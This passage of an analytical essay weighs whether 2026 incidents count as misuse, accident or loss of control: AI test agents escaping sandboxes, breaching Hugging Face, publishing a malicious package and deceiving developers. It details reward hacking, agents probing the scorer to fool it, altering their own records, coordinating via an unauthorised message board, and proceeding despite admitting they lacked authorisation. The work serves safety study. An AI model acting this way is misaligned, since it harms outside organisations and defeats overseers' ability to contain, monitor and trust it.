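The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which is responsible for the country's cyber security advice, linked the case to goal misalignment and to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal but in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, instead called it "AI system misuse". That judgement deserves little weight because an AI system wrote the explanation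 and the site warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

On the argument above, the gym case is not misuse. Bird did not launch an agent to break into anything, and wanting a place in a class is not wrongful. He could perhaps have foreseen trouble by the time he asked about the waiting list, since the assistant had already told him that it had got around one of the gym's rules. But he only asked whether something was possible, and the assistant went ahead and did it to a stranger.

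Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a general explanation in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). Developers train models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems. If that conflict can arise over a gym booking, a criminal's bad intentions may not fully explain why an agent attacked 60 extra organisations.

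### When a developer can blame the user

One objection to calling even Case A misuse is that the label could hide a defect in the model. Suppose the criminal, worried about the police, had told the agent to stay inside the manufacturer's network, and the model had ignored the instruction. The developer could describe the whole event as a crime by a user, ban the account and never investigate why its model had ignored a limit. An authorised tester who used the same model next would run into the same defect.

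Defects of this kind can come from training. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that the models involved had increasingly learned to cheat on their training tasks. One agent, for example, had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so it had no user to blame, as it would have had if a criminal had been running them.

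One reply is that several people can share responsibility for an incident that is still called misuse. The label identifies the person who started the harm and leaves open who else should answer for it. If a thief steals a car with faulty brakes and hits a pedestrian, the thief is to blame, but the manufacturer still has to fix the brakes. People can also be liable for harm they didn't intend. In the forum debate *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant argued that a dog's owner should pay for the stitches when the dog bites someone, but that nobody should treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly treats who answers for an AI system's conduct and how to govern the system as separate questions.

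Anthropic's response to the 2025 espionage campaign gives the reply some support, because the company treated the campaign as misuse and still improved its own defences. But those improvements were mostly ways to detect hostile users and their attacks, which made sense because people had directed the campaign. In Case A, the same measures might catch the next criminal sooner but leave the model just as likely to ignore limits.

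Sharing responsibility works only if somebody investigates the developer's role, and calling an incident misuse makes that less likely. If the agent used a hosted model, the developer may hold the best records of whether the model ignored an instruction, but it also gains the most from blaming the user.

The reply fails completely in Case B because the tester did not misuse the agent. Holding the developer responsible as well would not change that.

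## The case for accident

The tester in Case B and the laboratories whose agents attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026 wanted to measure what a model could do, and they lost track of it. None of them misused the agents. On the accident view, such an escape is a failure of engineering and supervision, because people built a weak sandbox, set a bad task or did not watch the agent.

The law professor Kate Klonick writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that OpenAI's models escaped "because someone left the door open". In her account, the company disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another company to harm with no outside oversight. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* reports that Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, who did not have all the details, also thought people had most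 likely set up the tests incorrectly.

Klonick cares about the label because different labels lead lawmakers to different remedies. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick sees this as a remedy for machines that are too powerful. She would prefer that companies that cut corners face independent audits of how they contain and test their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

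### The objection to "rogue" AI

Klonick also criticises how OpenAI told the story. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes, because it presents a model so advanced that it hacked a real company by accident. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise its products. OpenAI even brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models for cyber defence.

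Some AI ethicists similarly argued that companies avoid responsibility when they describe an AI system as making its own choices, according to a Los Angeles Times report that GovTech republished as *AI Agent’s Unauthorized Hack Fuels Calls for Stronger Safeguards*. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that even the most sophisticated agent will "sit there dormant until a human being prompts it". Timnit Gebru accused the companies of "turning one's bad practices into marketing material".

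This charge differs from the claim that OpenAI staged the attack, since a company can describe a real failure in flattering terms. Klonick and the programmer Simon Willison both reject the claim of staging. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face would have had to be part of the conspiracy.

Calling an incident an accident can also make the developer look better. Anthropic called its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That may well be right, but a company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason to prefer a fault in the test to a fault in the model. The classification should rest on evidence about what caused the incidents.

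### Impossible tasks and open connections

Much of that evidence concerns tasks that the agents could not complete. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, there were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR likewise found that the agents that tried to cheat through the package server usually had an impossible task.

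The agents also had a lot of time to look for other ways to succeed. OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, to test the limits of their abilities. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

The trouble in May had also begun with tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to make the package server fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note there asking others to upload it. The agents could exchange these notes without exploiting any flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the server.

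The instructions may also have contributed. According to Science News Explores, OpenAI says it prompted the agents in the July tests to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its technical report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how clearly it set limits.

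Anthropic's error was simpler. A misunderstanding with Irregular left the test environment connected to the internet, and the prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Klonick's metaphor of an open door fits this case, which Anthropic disclosed the day after her article appeared, better than it fits the OpenAI case she was writing about. OpenAI had closed the door, but its agents got through by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server.

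UK AISI left its connection open on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty prompts, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack). It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

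### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open network services. This was the alert after which the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.
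- **5 July:** after the package server failed, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands. These showed that agents had gained administrator-level control.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. After the last warning, the company blocked the flaws it knew about, removed the shared login from new test runs and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

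### The Morris worm

Schneier asks how the OpenAI case differs from the Morris worm, and why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. A jury convicted the worm's author under that law in 1990.

Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. He only wanted to gauge the size of the network, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). But Spafford, who had helped to fight the worm at Purdue University, wrote in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that Morris had not explained himself and that nobody could work out his motive from the code. The code contained no instructions to destroy data and no mechanism to stop the worm from spreading.

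The worm broke into machines in several ways. It could send commands to a mail program through a debugging feature, or give a user-lookup program more text than it had room for, so that the excess ran as code. It also guessed passwords, partly from a built-in list of 432 words, and got into machines that accepted users from other machines without a password.

Morris had tried to stop copies from piling up on the same machine. Each new copy was supposed to check for another, and if it found one, the program picked one of the two at random to quit. But Morris had one copy in seven skip the check and keep running, because he worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had it, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*.

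*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes further mistakes that its authors and their colleagues found when they took the worm apart at MIT. A copy that had lost the draw did not quit until it had collected a list of targets and tried some passwords. On a slow machine, the check could also time out, leaving both copies running. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made later checks more likely to fail. The worm spread much faster than Morris had expected, and people noticed it because it overloaded their machines.

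Morris could not call the worm back. He considered releasing a second worm to neutralise the first, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. He phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at about 3:30 the next morning with advice on how to stop the worm. But the network was overloaded and some sites had turned off their mail to protect themselves, so the warning took more than a day to get through.

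Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure, which the Foundation for American Innovation still repeats, is 6,000, or 10% of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis trace it to the day after the release, when MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. The 10% was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole internet. Spafford put the share at less than 5%, or about 3,000 machines at most, but didn't explain how he arrived at it.

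The worm is an awkward precedent for the accident view because only part of the harm was accidental. Morris deliberately released a program that broke into other people's computers, and Spafford thought he had probably started it on purpose and meant it to spread widely. Morris apparently did not intend to overload the computers. That puts him closer to the criminal in Case A than to the tester in Case B. OpenAI has a better claim that its incident was an accident, because it did not mean to break into anyone's systems.

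OpenAI, however, had much clearer warnings than Morris, who misjudged how his own program would behave, because it had already seen its agents break into a server. A Cornell commission concluded that Morris probably did not intend the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. Someone could reach a similar verdict on a company without accusing it of wanting the attack. Spafford warned that excusing people because they claimed to have intended no damage might encourage others.

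### Whether bad tests explain the behaviour

Faulty set-ups cannot be the only cause. AISI found that, in some runs, an agent took unsanctioned action even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. At OpenAI, a model had already solved 7% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

In an interview with Science News Explores, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the OpenAI case to a closed-book exam. If a teacher tells a student to try as hard as possible, and the student breaks into the teacher's office to look for the answers, the student has clearly not done what the teacher meant. The break-in would be easier to understand if the exam had impossible questions, but most students would leave those questions blank.

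AISI's own lessons from the incident suggest a reply. AISI says that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and that good containment should not rely on the model's restraint. On this view, evaluators should plan for an agent that probes its limits, as engineers plan for strong winds on a bridge, and an escape is a failure of the containment's design.

This is good advice for the next test, but the objection about causes still stands, because the models still had a tendency that needed containing. That tendency may come partly from engineering errors during training. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a social media post showing a particular time, although the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used it to change the time and received a reward.

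If training errors count as accidents, the accident view can explain both the agent's behaviour and the broken sandbox. But then it overlaps with misalignment, because the developer's mistake has produced a model that uses means the developer did not want. In Case B, the tester might have set up the agent badly and the developer might have trained the model badly. Calling the spread an accident would not show which of them had more to fix.

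### Accident or negligence

An accident can result from negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on the harm people could have foreseen and the precautions available to them.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay calls the OpenAI incident a "normal accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management could not prevent every failure in a complex system. The essay concludes that society should learn from such accidents and get better at responding to them, and warns against simply banning whole categories of experiments.

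Perrow's idea fits the unknown flaw that the agents used on 8 July, but it fits the preceding weeks less well because the management was far from flawless. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the package server and still did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again.

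OpenAI can reply that the warnings look clearer in hindsight and that it had fixed the flaws it knew about. Those fixes explain why it might have expected the server to stay secure, but they do not answer Williams's complaint that OpenAI failed to monitor the server after agents had already taken it over.

Anthropic had no comparable warning because it did not know that its test environment was online, but it could have checked the connection before the tests began. AISI knew that its connection was open, and its agents acted against outsiders a few days after OpenAI disclosed its own role in the Hugging Face attack. AISI's set-up was different from OpenAI's, but by then there was public evidence that agents running with reduced safeguards could attack outsiders to pass a test.

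The tester in Case B would have had even more warning by the end of 2026. If only a sentence in the prompt kept the agent inside the manufacturer's network, the tester could hardly call the spread unforeseeable. A tester could more fairly call the escape bad luck if they had blocked outside addresses and monitored the agent throughout, but it still got out through an unknown flaw.

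## The case for loss of control

An agent may keep looking for a way out of its sandbox even when a careful tester blocks outside addresses and watches it throughout. On the loss-of-control view, this tendency matters more than any flaw in the sandbox. But people who use the label "loss of control" may mean either that the agent stopped following its operator's wishes or that nobody could stop it.

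Whether an agent does what its operator wanted and whether people can stop it are separate questions. The agents that UK AISI tested in July 2026 went beyond what their operator wanted, but staff shut them down within an hour of the alert. A worm may be impossible to recall even if it spreads exactly as its author ordered.

Some definitions combine the two claims. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes a system that "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or undo the unwanted results. The report cites the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, as a sign that policymakers now take the risk seriously. The bill's definition requires only that a system act against instructions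 or beyond its intended scope.

Much of the evidence on the first claim, that agents stopped following their operators' wishes, comes from what the agents wrote while working.

### What OpenAI's agents wrote

Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they act, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents attacking Hugging Face recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found that the agents often did. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, using "HF infra" to mean Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

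The prompt set at least one clear limit for the agents. According to METR, it told them to exploit the target through one specific vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used any other method.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but wrote "We should continue", noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

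A few agents refused. METR found one that recognised the attack as malicious and kept out of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". These refusals suggest that the models could recognise the limit and act on it, though they seldom did.

Other agents showed some restraint. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials. Another found email credentials in the hijacked Modal container and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It consulted the message board first, and a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering. METR thinks that agent probably took part in the hacking.

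Agents could also lead each other to set aside their doubts. OpenAI describes one that was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that the user had asked it to exploit the test target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

No agent in METR's transcripts alerted a human. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one, or posted their concerns on the message board instead.

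METR's finding about scope rests on a small sample, and a chain of thought can leave out what led a model to act. In earlier research cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, models did not always disclose their reasoning, so the absence of a motive from the text is hard to interpret. An explicit admission is better evidence. Whether or not a model can know anything, an agent that writes that it lacks permission and then goes ahead has at least registered the limit and failed to follow it.

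### Claude's doubts about what was real

The evidence from Anthropic's models is less clear, because they sometimes mistook real systems for part of a simulation. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, and was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged, and went ahead.

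Its prompt had told it much the same thing, so the operator was partly to blame for the mistake. But Claude also had evidence that something was wrong. To publish the package, it had to register with PyPI, which required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free email provider and registered that way. Few simulations would be thorough enough to include all of this.

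UK AISI's most serious case is even harder to interpret. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent, another copy of Mythos 5, had mistaken a real open-source project for part of the test. It at first ruled out one form of attack because that would cause "real-world harm", then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote that this was "happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack.

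iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent seems to have believed the developers it was deceiving were part of the test, even though it thought GitHub was real, so the apparent admission may not be one. UK AISI said in August that its analysis so far presented "a mixed picture" and that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

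An agent that sincerely mistakes a real company for a fictional one has misunderstood the situation, not abandoned its operator's wishes. In both of these cases, however, the agent's conclusion about what was staged allowed it to carry on. If models tend to resolve doubts in ways that let them continue, an operator cannot count on them to stop. Two cases are too few to establish such a tendency, and another Claude model, the internal one in Anthropic's review, did stop once it concluded that its target was real.

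IST also describes an incident at OpenAI that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. An internal model had explicit instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could open a public pull request on GitHub.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI itself calls its agents' behaviour "misaligned", although it describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" in which several unusual conditions coincided. It says four patterns contributed: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

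The first pattern, which researchers call reward hacking, can arise from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the result, a model that produces that result by breaking into the system that runs the test scores as high as one that solves the problem.

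After the attack, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from the training of the research model behind most of it. During one training run, the model had probed its environment in out-of-bounds ways more and more often, and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one such case, the agent that copied a hidden software library had briefly considered whether this was allowed and written, "We just need solve. Fine."

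OpenAI found a similar trend in agents' messages. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from legitimate training, in which models learn to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. The research model had also trained while agents could use the package server as a message board and a way onto the internet, so it may have practised both.

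This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. OpenAI published the trends for a single training run and did not show how much of the later behaviour they explain. To find out, it would have to train a similar model without the faulty tasks and compare the two.

When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The model can evidently follow limits much better in some settings than in others. This helps an operator who controls the setting, but it does not mean that the tendency has gone.

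Evidence of the same problem at Anthropic is weaker. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, tried to reach the internet in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded roughly one time in five. Obsolete reports that the AI safety researcher Tim Hua estimated from public data that the model broke out of its sandbox in about 10,000 training attempts. Hua also inferred that it was probably rewarded for doing so.

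### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, the program that marks the test.

By the time of the attack, many agents had little need for a solution. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the target. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and expected a second check on whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They hoped to find out how this check worked so they could fool it.

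The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30%. METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of someone else's attempt could reveal either a solution or something about the scoring.

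The disagreement is partly about emphasis. In the post accompanying its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

Still, the attack looks more worrying if the agent was studying the scorer than if it was stealing a solution to cheat on one task. An agent that studies the scorer is trying to influence how its operator judges its work, and operators rely on such judgements to find out what a model is doing. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, mostly to fool the scorer.

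### How serious the departures were

METR's report treats the attack as a case of misalignment but does not rate its overall severity. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and their agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. By working together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks they could not have reached alone. But in a summary of METR's findings for Redwood, Greenblatt wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A typical example of the most severe deception the investigators found was a malicious pull request with a misleading description.

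OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" that shows that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. It does not say that the attack was one.

IST has tried to make such judgements more systematic with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators, or kinds of behaviour that would be worrying if they occurred:

- scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the operator does not share
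- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access or permissions that nobody granted
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment after release

A documented case of one of these behaviours is an "indication". The number, seriousness and setting of the indications determine which of six warning levels applies.

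| Level | Name | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real-world use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across several deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
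| 5 | Emergency | Control has broken down, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

On 6 August, IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI incidents at Level 2. It reasoned that the agents had acted on real systems, which took the incidents beyond Level 1, and that every incident involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

IST's own criteria seem to support a higher level than the Level 2 it chose, though a lower one could be argued for because all these agents were taking part in tests. In the AISI case, which IST considered the most concerning, it found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and three in one case are among the signs of Level 4. IST does not explain why it stopped at Level 2. It also wrote its assessment almost three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their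 detailed reports.

The rating reflects whether agents exceed their limits more than whether anyone can stop them. Only Level 5 involves a complete breakdown of control, so an incident can rank fairly high even if the operator can still switch the agent off.

### Whether an agent needs aims of its own

Critics of the loss-of-control label can point out that the agents were working on the tasks they had been given. IST itself observes that the agents seemed to be focused on completing a task, or appearing to, and not on "any broader goal". UK AISI also says that its agent acted as it did to solve the challenge. On this objection, "loss of control" wrongly suggests that the agents rebelled, when they were only trying too hard to complete a badly specified task.

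How the agents treated their own runs gives the objection some support. METR found that some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results might help other agents. One promised to crash its own target program, then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to keep the promise, arguing that the information would "save hundreds", and it decided to go ahead. An agent that put its own survival or success first would be very unlikely to have agreed.

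The same behaviour also counts against the objection, because these agents were no longer just doing their assigned tasks. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own task and started gathering access and credentials for the group. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Even if none had started with a goal of its own, they had picked up new goals from one another.

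A more general reply is that an agent can cause harm without independent aims, by pursuing the aim it has and ignoring the limits that came with it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who attributes the danger to "competence" and not "malevolence". They also describe an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers trained a model on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the model ignored it and kept going right. The model had not rebelled in any ordinary sense, but it was no longer doing what its trainers wanted, and they could not have predicted this from its performance in training.

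Obsolete makes a similar point about people who dismissed the OpenAI attack as a case of faulty rewards. A faulty reward can cause an agent to escape human control, so the two explanations are compatible.

One problem with this reply is that if ignoring a limit is enough for loss of control, a great deal of faulty software might qualify. But most faulty software stops when it is blocked. OpenAI's agents searched for another way in and asked for help, and the attack continued until Hugging Face cut them off. That persistence makes "loss of control" a more reasonable description of what happened with the agents than of an ordinary software error, such as a bad spreadsheet formula.

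### An agent that disobeys a criminal

Suppose again that the criminal in Case A told the agent to stay inside the manufacturer's network, and that it spread to 60 other organisations anyway. The agent has gone against its operator's wishes, just as it would have if the operator had been honest. A critic could again say that the agent had no aim of its own, because it was after a ransom and every new victim was another possible source of one. But the harm to the 60 organisations is the same whether or not the agent spread in pursuit of a ransom.

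The agent's chain of thought, if anyone could recover it, would help to show what kind of failure this was. If the agent wrote that a supplier's server was off limits and then broke into it, it behaved like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If it thought the server belonged to the manufacturer, it was closer to Claude in the PyPI run, and "mistake" would be a fairer description. If the criminal intended the limit but never stated it, the agent would still have escaped, but it would not have ignored an instruction.

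Copying the agent could make disobedience more likely. If the copies on 400 machines could exchange messages, one that paused at the edge of the manufacturer's network might get a "GO" from another copy and treat it as an order from the criminal. The criminal would probably also remove the harness and standing instructions that kept OpenAI's model within bounds, since they would hinder the attack on the manufacturer. Without them, the agent might follow anyone's limits less closely, including the criminal's.

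## How risk taxonomies sort the case, and the argument for more than one label

If a criminal's agent ignores an order to stay inside one company's network, the criminal has misused an AI system and, at least in part, lost control of it. Taxonomies of AI risk are meant to help people sort such events. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) present a database whose latest version lists 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They found that people often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same one.

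A taxonomy works as a procedure for labeling an event based on facts such as who acted and what they intended. Cases A and B are a useful test because the agent does exactly the same things in both. We assume for now that neither the criminal nor the tester told the agent to go beyond the manufacturer.

### Intended and unintended harm

The simplest taxonomy has two labels, misuse and accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described it as the prevailing approach at the time. Misuse risks come from people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accident risks involve harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". One event can meet both definitions, because the first is about a person and the second is about a system. Case A meets both, since the criminal was malicious and the agent also did something the criminal had not intended, while Case B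 is only an accident.

Each label suggests a remedy. Calling a case misuse suggests changing the motives, incentives or access of a malicious person, while calling it an accident suggests making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels describe only the last step in the chain of events leading to harm. Their example was a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

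Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added structural risk, for situations in which changing one person's behaviour would barely change the danger. Case B could be structural as well as accidental. If clients always choose the cheapest tester, and the cheapest testers leave their agents unattended, a more careful tester might have prevented this escape but would probably have lost the contract.

Negligence is harder to place. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), one commenter put negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can carry blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. On Shah's usage, Case B is an accident whether the tester was careless or unlucky, so the label does not distinguish negligence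 from bad luck.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts cyberattacks under malicious use, and both reliability problems and loss of control under malfunctions. In Case A, the attack on the manufacturer therefore falls under malicious use and the spread falls under malfunctions. Malfunctions can happen to criminal users too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier report in the series, said that malfunctions can create serious risks "even when users have no intention to cause harm", which does not exclude users who do intend harm.

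The 2026 report defines reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intended. It separates present-day unintended behaviour from loss of control, so the spread is a reliability failure in both cases unless regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report also allows for the possibility that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control. "Malfunction" is an odd heading for such a system, because it would be doing what it was designed or told to do.

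The third category, systemic risks, covers harms from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. Neither case fits this category, but the European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and a big enough escape might qualify under that meaning.

### Whose intentions count

A label that depends on intent also depends on whose intent the definition refers to. In Google DeepMind's paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, it is usually the developer's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define four areas of risk:

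- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI system to do something harmful that its developer did not want.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

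Google DeepMind (2025) calls the third area "accidents" in its summary of the paper, but the area is narrower than the accident view of the Hugging Face attack, which focuses on human errors such as a weak sandbox. Shah and colleagues sort cases by what the AI system "knew", a word they use broadly to cover any reason for the harmful output that lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. An AI that jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. If training rewarded the harmful behaviour, the result is misalignment. By this test the Hugging Face attack looks like misalignment, because many agents wrote that the company was out of bounds and because training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

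In Case A, the attack on the manufacturer is misuse, but the spread is not, because the criminal did not ask for it. The spread is misalignment if the agent had information showing that the other systems belonged to someone else, and probably a mistake if it did not. The same test applies to the spread in Case B.

The paper's definition of misuse does not cover a criminal who also trained the model, because the attack on the manufacturer would then be what the developer wanted. The same is true of a state agency that uses its own model. The definitions suit a company worried about its customers better than an investigator who does not yet know who built the agent.

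*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Deliberately spreading uncontrolled agents counts as malicious use, while an AI that leaks out by accident is an organisational risk. Case A falls between these, because the criminal released the agent deliberately but did not want it to be uncontrolled. Case B is an organisational risk if the tester's procedures failed. Either case might also involve a rogue AI if the agent pursued a flawed objective to an extreme, which the paper calls proxy gaming. Case C could go under the AI race, where the paper discusses cyberwarfare.

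Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, base their taxonomy on accountability. It is a decision tree of five questions about the people who created the AI:

1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the label is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
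4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the label is wilful indifference.
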